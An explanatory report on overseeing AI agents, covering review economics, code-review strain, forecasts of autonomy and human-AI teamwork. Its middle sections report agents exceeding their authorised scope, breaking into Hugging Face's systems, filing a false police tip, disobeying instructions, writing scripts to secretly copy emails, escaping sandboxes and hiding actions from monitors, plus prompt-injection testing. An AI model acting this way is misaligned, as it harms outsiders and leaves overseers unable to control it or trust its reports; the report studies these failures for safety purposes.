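Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The owner of a company's customer database would probably be more careful about approving a command to delete it. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

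Outside testers examined the classifier too. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with artificial examples, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an agent in a web page or document. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls Anthropic's claims here big ones and says he would love to believe that it has solved the problem. But even with no successes in 72 scenarios, as many as 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. The same models without auto mode resisted all but 0.09% of the attacks, so it is hard to tell from this test how much the classifier contributes.

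Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple rule can tell an organisation when to pay for a human reviewer. Review is worthwhile if

p × c × L > C

where p is the probability that the agent gets a job wrong, c is the probability that the reviewer catches the mistake in time, L is the loss if nobody catches it, and C is the cost of the review. In the examples below, which are illustrative, a review costs $30 and catches 60% of mistakes.

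| Agent's failure rate | Loss from a mistake | Average loss prevented per job | Worth $30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $24 | No |
| 2% | $200 | $2.40 | No |
| 20% | $50,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
| 2% | $50,000 | $600 | Yes |

With $50,000 at stake, a $30 review is still worth paying for when the agent fails only 2% of the time. The reviewer will find nothing wrong with at least 98 jobs in 100, but each review prevents an average loss of $600. With $200 at stake, it's cheaper to accept the mistakes, even if one job in five goes wrong. The break-even loss is C / (p × c), or $250 at a 20% failure rate and $2,500 at 2%. An agent that fails one-tenth as often can therefore work unreviewed on jobs with ten times as much at stake.

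The result also depends on how carefully people review. If they catch only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even loss at a 2% failure rate rises from $2,500 to about $11,000.

The rule also shows what a person adds after an automatic check. Suppose that 2% of jobs include a dangerous action that would cost $50,000, and a classifier stops 89% of these, leaving an expected loss of $110 per job. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. A reviewer that inattentive would prevent less than $6 of the remaining loss, which wouldn't justify a $30 review. One who caught 60% would prevent $66. It would make sense to replace hundreds of quick approvals with a few careful reviews of the most consequential actions.

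The averages are misleading in some important cases. A company that couldn't survive a particular loss should guard against it even if review would be too expensive under the rule. The probability of unauthorised actions is also much harder to estimate than that of ordinary failures. A company can count how many of an agent's bug fixes didn't work, but it may have no record of an agent doing something that nobody had imagined.

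### When reviewers run out of time

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set engineers a goal of doubling their productivity with AI within a year, measured by the number of pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

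The company reached its goal after ten months, but the number of code reviewers didn't keep up. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
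| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so about nine times as many went through without human review. Much of the remaining human review was approval without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved roughly twice as many as before.

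Less review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that these measures miss many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. If engineers no longer read most of the code, they may also take longer to find its problems.

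The doubling isn't all due to AI. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, the researchers' main estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by 46%. That figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company also paid for unlimited use of the tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. Most companies would probably see a smaller increase in output, and so less pressure on reviewers.

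Software companies disagree about how much human review to keep. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that sees human review as the obstacle to AI's promised productivity gains, and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the most extreme version of the first position and tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". He et al. suggest that companies decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and set targets for the depth of review as well as the volume of code. That fits the cost rule better than either extreme, because a change to a payment system justifies far more of a reviewer's time than a change to the colour of a button.

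### Agents that acted beyond scope in 2026

The best-documented case happened between 11 and 13 July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal cybersecurity test. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI as calling the agents' actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, an internal research model carried out most of the activity, and the agents obtained limited private data. OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected.

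The agents were still pursuing their assigned goal, and they could do this much damage only because they were capable. A weaker agent would have failed the test without breaching Hugging Face. Human oversight also came too late. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems.

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised actions in its tests. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one agent tried to trick a person into running malicious code. According to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026), the institute found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. With so few runs, the underlying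 rate in those tests could plausibly be from 5% to 14%. The rate could be very different in ordinary use, where agents have other tasks and permissions.

In September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI presumably expected the model to be useful, so this is a clear case of capability and restraint not improving together.

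Some incidents involved no break-in. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip and submitted a federal form after being told not to (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the behaviour was a side effect of a safety measure, training models to resist prompt injection.

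The count of known incidents is probably too low. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

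### What developers changed

OpenAI had begun to change how it monitors agents before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own systems. In July, it said it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. Its new safety system checks the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because each step can look acceptable when the overall result isn't. For example, copying a file to a temporary folder and making a folder public are each harmless, but together they can leak the file.

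In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes stronger isolation for agents in training and much wider automatic monitoring. The monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding a possible problem. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it's a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. After the July attack ended, about six days passed before the first sign that OpenAI had noticed anything.

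The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed for the activity it covers. That is expensive, but incidents can be expensive too. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the July attack probably cost OpenAI between $4 million and $15 million, not including anything Hugging Face spent.

The new measures didn't prevent another incident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training restarted on 1 October, 11 days later. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found several ways out, which the company says it fixed. It also says they found no easy way to reach the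 internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

On 22 October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training now runs without internet access, which limits the damage an agent could do during training. But customers will still want agents that can use the internet, and OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and on the model behaving safely to control those.

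Developers have strong incentives to oversee their agents well, but they don't bear all the losses when oversight fails. In the July attack, OpenAI decided how much to spend on oversight, and Hugging Face suffered the break-in. A company that counts only its own losses will spend too little on oversight. Lawsuits could change this. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* reports that California is one of a dozen states suing OpenAI, and that its complaint of 17 November cites the Hugging Face attack and asks for civil penalties.

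### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that people should always keep some control. The four researchers worked at Hugging Face and wrote the paper more than a year before the attack on the company. They rank systems in five levels by how much the model controls. At the first level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between branches of the program. At the third, it picks tools, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

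At the first four levels, developers decide what code the system can use, so they can block a dangerous action in advance, such as contact with an outside party. An agent that writes its own code could create a route to that action that nobody anticipated. The researchers considered 14 values, including privacy, accuracy and safety. They found that some benefits grow with autonomy, notably efficiency and helpfulness, but so do the risks to safety, security and privacy. They saw no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy, so they favoured semi-autonomous systems that have limits and that people can reliably override.

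They argue from reasoning and examples, and don't measure how much harm each level of autonomy causes. Their definition of full autonomy is also ambiguous. In their table, any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous. That would include the coding agents many developers use every day, even when a person is watching. Elsewhere they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent confined to a test environment wouldn't meet that definition, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face would.

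Supporters of more autonomous agents reply that people can supervise without approving every step. Anthropic describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters". Mitchell and colleagues could accept much of this, since they ask for meaningful control and the ability to say no, not for a prompt before every action. The two sides disagree about how far a developer can loosen control before people can no longer intervene reliably.

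Evidence from 2026 shows problems with both approving each step and relying on monitoring. Approval offers little protection if people refuse only one dangerous command in seven. But people can intervene only if they learn about a problem in time, and in July OpenAI didn't. Monitoring is a reasonable substitute for approval when actions are reversible and someone can stop the agent quickly. Someone needs to check an action beforehand if it is irreversible or the agent might be able to hide it.

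That person also needs independent information. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. They would have been much less useful if they had seen only the computers' own report and a button marked "approve".

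## How soon could agents work without human direction?

By the end of 2028, agents will probably be able to finish week-long software tasks unsupervised at least half the time, if the tasks are well specified and easy to check. Predicting when they will choose worthwhile goals for themselves is much harder, because nobody has a measure of self-direction comparable to the time horizon.

### The argument for "soon"

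The case for a near date rests on five premises, which can be tested separately:

1. The time horizon keeps doubling every few months.
2. Results on tests carry over to real work.
3. Models' judgment improves even where feedback is slow.
4. Oversight costs less for each hour of work an agent does.
5. Developers and governments allow agents to run this way.

Self-direction needs all five. Unsupervised execution of verifiable tasks can do without better judgment, because a program can check the result.

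If each of the five premises had an independent 80% chance of holding through 2028, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. Without the premise about judgment, it would be 41%. These figures are illustrative, and the premises aren't independent. For example, AI that speeds up AI research would probably both lengthen horizons and improve judgment, which makes it more likely that all the premises hold. Still, the whole argument isn't nearly certain just because each premise is plausible.

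### Extrapolating from hours to months

If the horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it will reach L in d × log₂(L / H) months. The result depends heavily on H. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of the non-profit 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the strongest models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is probably the horizon at 50% success, since it is about four times the nine hours that Naam projects for OpenAI's models at 80% success. For real work at OpenAI, Naam estimates a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% success.

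The table shows how many months each horizon would take to reach a working week (40 hours), a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours). The last row starts from the 50% horizon implied by OpenAI's published success rates for October.

| Starting horizon | Success rate | Doubling time | Working week | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours, projected from tests | 50% | 3.6 months | Now | 7 | 20 |
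| 16 minutes, real work | 80% | 3.6 months | 26 | 33 | 46 |
| 16 minutes, real work | 80% | 7 months | 51 | 65 | 90 |
| 2 hours 13 minutes, real work | 50% | 5 months | 21 | 31 | 49 |

Each row assumes that growth continues at a constant rate and is not a forecast. The rows also use different success rates and kinds of task. Starting from October 2026, Naam's 16 minutes would grow to a working week in December 2028 at the faster pace and in January 2031 at the slower one.

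OpenAI's 80% horizon has recently grown much more slowly than either. In the rough fit to OpenAI's records, it rose from 13 minutes to 16 in seven months, and at that rate it would take more than a decade to reach 40 hours. The case that agents could soon work without human direction therefore depends less on the exact doubling time in METR's tests than on whether reliability in real work starts to improve at a similar pace.

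The doubling could slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending on computing power. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow tenfold in a year while it is small, but once it is a large share of the total budget, it can't outgrow that budget for long. METR's November estimate of a 3.6-month doubling time shows no slowdown so far.

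Even a very long horizon might not be enough to replace an engineer. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, had used time horizons to predict when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say this method has "huge weaknesses". They don't know which horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite horizon does.

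### METR's study inside Anthropic

Progress could also accelerate if AI helps build better AI. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examined data on staff, training compute and models that the company hadn't released, and conducted about 15 interviews.

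METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). The pace has therefore risen by a factor of 1.9 (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8). Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the factor ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. The lower figure could mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

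The index has other limits. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that it mostly covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times.

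METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The index is rising 14 points a year faster than before, so AI would account for about 11 of those points. AI alone would then have raised the pace from 15 points a year to 26, or 1.7 times the old rate. If the overall pace is only 1.4 times the old rate, as the lower estimate has it, the same 80% share would mean that AI alone raised it to 1.3 times. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

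This acceleration came mostly from AI assisting people. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more, but for now its study is better evidence that people and agents work quickly together than that agents can do research without people.

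Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers these polls very weak evidence. In a post on an earlier survey, METR (2026) cites a finding that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by an average of 40 percentage points.

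Even if the 12-fold estimate is accurate, the whole company wouldn't become 12 times as fast. Suppose half of a project's time is spent on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and the other half is spent waiting for training runs. The project would then take 0.5 + 0.5 / 12, or 54%, of its former time, so it would be about 1.8 times as fast.

### Did AI cause the acceleration?

According to Naam, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that their analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI. Naam also thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with the leading models.

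METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but more spending on researchers, data and small experiments could have. 凤凰网 reports that METR also looked at hiring, data and algorithms. The two explanations, higher spending and AI's own contribution, overlap because money spent on running research agents counts as both.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Before the study, the public may also have been given too low an estimate of the speed-up. METR compared Anthropic's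 August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, although it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident. On balance, the study is evidence for faster growth in time horizons. It provides much less evidence about judgment, because the index leaves out most work that requires judgment.

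### Will judgment and oversight keep up?

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, expects AI to automate AI research in much the same way as mathematics. In his Hinton Lectures in November, he argued that AI produced more mathematical advances in October than were made in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He acknowledges that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but says it also attracts far more money and attention.

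The analogy is strongest for research whose results can be scored quickly. An agent can try hundreds of changes to a small training run and keep those that lower the error. It can't as easily test whether a change will still help in a run a thousand times larger, or whether the company should be working on something else. Those decisions need the research taste that OpenAI's staff still find lacking in their agents.

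Oversight should take less time as agents make fewer mistakes, because people can leave more jobs unreviewed. But longer tasks leave more to check. If a reviewer needs an hour to check a day of an agent's work, checking a working month takes about 21 hours. A mistake on the third day could also ruin the rest of the month, so the reviewer would have to check the work along the way.

Companies will therefore want other AI models to do the reviewing. Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become extremely hard for people to follow, which would leave companies little choice. But he warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). A drop in detected problems could then mean either that agents had become safer or that the checks had become easier to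 fool.

### Forecasts of different events

METR's study led several forecasters to publish new estimates in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's estimates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published two conversations, one with Paul Christiano (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) and one between researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the new forecasts on his blog, thezvi. OpenAI's date, reported by The Indian Express, is a company target.

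| Who, and when in 2026 | Event | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, 10 November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November | AI can take over AI research | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, 16 November | Superintelligence, much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year |
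| Kokotajlo, 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, 27 November | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |

The AI Futures Project calls the first event in its forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median date for SAR from about 2030 to 2027, and METR's study was the biggest reason. Even on its most aggressive settings, the group's own model had estimated less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026.

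The group used several methods to estimate a new date for SAR. A simple extrapolation of research taste gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation gives late 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group also took its existing model, kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's result, and got a median of February 2027.

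These dates share much of their evidence, so they are not independent confirmation. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and some on the self-reports that METR considers very weak. The February date has a further problem. In the typical simulated future that matches METR's result, AI models already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's result was also so surprising that the model itself may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues take that possibility seriously, but say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about where the model went wrong.

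In the automation data, people still supervise the tasks that Claude "leads", so even if Claude led every task in 2027, Anthropic might still need all its researchers.

Some of the disagreement between forecasters arises because they are predicting different events. Erdil's median of 2040 and Christiano's one-in-three chance within a year are compatible, because AI could surpass human experts long before it had automated every job, including physical ones. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is mainly about a still later stage, when AI transforms the economy. They expect this to take decades, because organisations and institutions change slowly even when the technology is ready. An agent doing a researcher's job in one company in 2028 would not contradict their forecast.

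Erdil's and Kokotajlo's probabilities for the same event differ by a factor of at least 2.5. They both considered the difference fairly small, since even a 20% chance would justify preparing for the event. But it matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to expect the event before 2029, because only Kokotajlo's estimate makes that more likely than not.

Nearly everyone in the table is also forecasting something more demanding than unsupervised work. An agent can finish a week of specified programming without outperforming the best researchers. Many agents could therefore be working unsupervised by 2028 even if the sceptical forecasts about SAR are right, and the forecasts of an early SAR don't show that agents will soon be reliable at ordinary office work.

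### What could delay deployment

The AI Futures Project's forecast for SAR assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Christiano's one-in-three figure assumes that developers don't slow down. A slowdown is now a realistic possibility. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, although President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November, OpenAI published figures on how much better its models had become at predicting text during pretraining, and proposed using this measure to regulate the pace.

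Supporters of a slowdown disagree on how far it should go. In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate that agreement.

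A six-month pause would delay every milestone by about six months. An agreement that halved the rate of progress would double every interval in the extrapolation table, so Naam's 16 minutes would take 52 months instead of 26 to become a working week.

Security failures can delay agents even without an agreement to slow down, as happened in September, when OpenAI paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. He fears developers couldn't safely slow down later if someone could steal a powerful model in the meantime.

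Liability is likely to have a more uneven effect. If courts make developers pay for damage like the Hugging Face break-in, companies will have a reason to keep people involved wherever a mistake could harm outsiders. They will have less reason to involve people when an agent repairs code in an isolated copy of a project, where a bad result wastes only computing time.

### Unsupervised execution and self-direction by 2028

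Agents already complete short tasks without supervision, and the evidence favours a large expansion by the end of 2028. They would need to sustain only part of their recent rate of progress to finish week-long, verifiable software tasks half the time. They are less likely than not to reach 80% success on ordinary requests that take a working week, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI would have to start growing several times faster than it has. Companies will probably first let agents work alone on tasks whose results can be tested and undone. They may still routinely require human approval for irreversible actions long after agents are capable of taking them.

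Self-direction will probably come first within AI research, where companies have the strongest incentive to develop it. SAR would require a lot of it, since a company without human researchers would need agents to choose the experiments and decide which results to pursue, though people would still have set the overall aim of building better AI. By the end of 2028, agents may well choose many small questions within a programme that people have laid out. They are less likely to set the programme themselves, and to do it well enough that people stop checking their choices. METR's evidence of acceleration makes this more plausible than it seemed a year ago, but in the same study people directed the work that mattered most.

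If an agent proposed, tested and completed an important training advance without human direction, that would be much stronger evidence of self-direction than another rise in the capability index. Outside evaluators would also need to see the ideas the agent rejected, to tell whether it had chosen well or had tried so many things that one worked.

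## When does a human-AI team do better than AI alone?

A human-AI team does better than AI alone when the person notices something useful that the AI misses, and the team gives the person's judgment the right weight. In experiments, people working with AI have usually done better than people without it, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. Results for creative tasks are more encouraging, though they come from few experiments and old models.

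### Augmentation and synergy

Augmentation means that the team does better than the person alone (T > H, where T and H are the performance of the team and the human). Synergy means that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone (T > max(H, A), where A is the performance of the AI).

A team can have augmentation without synergy. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, an AI model 73%, and people who could see the model's predictions 69%. Seeing the predictions raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but using the model alone would have given the most accurate answers.

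The same experimenters used the same design to test how well people identify birds in photographs, again with a model that was right 73% of the time. People alone were right 81% of the time, and the team reached 90%, so this team did have synergy.

If we assume that the person and the model made their mistakes independently, we can estimate how well people chose between their own answer and the model's. On hotel reviews, exactly one of the two would be right about 48% of the time, and the team's overall accuracy implies that it sided with the right one in about 60% of those cases. Always siding with the model would have been right in 69% of them. On birds, the team sided with the right one in about 86% of such cases. Thomas Malone, quoted in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, suggests a reason: people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing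 when to trust it.

### Results from 106 experiments

These two cases come from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare results on different scales, the researchers converted each one into Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

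| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against human alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Same, where people were stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where AI was stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

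On average, then, teams showed augmentation but not synergy. They could score above people and probably above AI, yet below the better of the two, because the better partner differs between experiments. A team easily beats a weak AI model, which raises the average in the second row, but it tends to fall short of a strong one.

The last two rows show how much depends on which partner is stronger. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so where the AI was stronger, the weaker partner nearly always decided. As AI models improve, they will be the stronger partner on more tasks, and teams organised this way will more often do worse than AI alone.

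Results varied widely around the average. Among decision tasks scored by accuracy, 44% of the results showed synergy. The comparison is also slightly unfair to teams, because the researchers used the results to identify the better partner. When two partners are nearly equal, the one that happens to score higher will look better than it is. The analysis excludes any task that one partner can't do alone. Someone who can't read music might write a string quartet with an AI model's help, but there would be no "human alone" score for comparison.

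Human-AI teams might do better if they were designed better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same set of studies and found that most gave people little chance to learn how to use the AI. It also found tentative evidence that synergy was higher in studies where participants got feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

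Dividing the work may also help. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, an AI model estimated how likely a person was to classify each image correctly. It classified the images it was more likely to get right, by its own estimate, and passed the rest to people. The team was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone. But only three of the 106 experiments divided the work in advance, and their pooled result (0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87) is too uncertain to show a benefit.

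### The 2026 update

Most of the AI in the 2024 analysis sorted or predicted things instead of generating text or pictures. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without outlying experiments, that loss shrinks to −0.20.

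Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can be used to test whether AI helps people, but not whether a human-AI team does better than AI alone. In the 2024 analysis, synergy rose from −0.56 for experiments published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023, which might have been the start of a trend. The new average doesn't suggest that the trend continued, although it covers different systems and tasks.

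Again, teams that divided the work between the person and the AI tended to have more synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is only an association, since those experiments may have differed in other ways.

AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A model from a different company made the same screening decision 90% of the time and the same final decision on inclusion 83% of the time. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best available in October 2026.

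### What the evidence says about creative work

The 2026 average combines decision and creative tasks, so it can't show whether the better result for creative tasks in 2024 still holds. That earlier result was also uncertain, because the estimate of 0.19 comes from 34 of the 370 results and its confidence interval includes zero. The firmer finding is that, relative to the stronger partner working alone, teams did significantly better on creative tasks than on decision tasks.

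The 2024 team suggested that creation tasks combine parts that need insight with routine parts, such as filling in the details of a picture, that AI can do as well or better. The person and the AI can therefore each do the parts they are good at. In most of the decision tasks, each made the whole decision, and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

On creation tasks, human-AI teams did far better than AI alone (g = 1.07), a much larger advantage than they had over people alone (g = 0.52). But the experiments all came out by mid-2023, so the AI they used was no better than early GPT-4 and often much worse. Much of the teams' advantage over AI alone may have disappeared as models improved.

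"Creation" was also a broad category. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) lists summarising social media posts and answering questions in a chat as examples. In one of the summary experiments, AI drafts that people edited scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the unedited drafts and 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves. People given a mediocre draft may have fixed its sentences when they would have done better to start again.

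In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) reviewed 28 studies of creativity with 8,214 participants. People with AI produced somewhat more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27, interval 0.02 to 0.53). AI alone was about as creative as people alone (g = −0.05). A separate meta-analysis of 17 studies, *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation*, also found no significant difference between AI and people.

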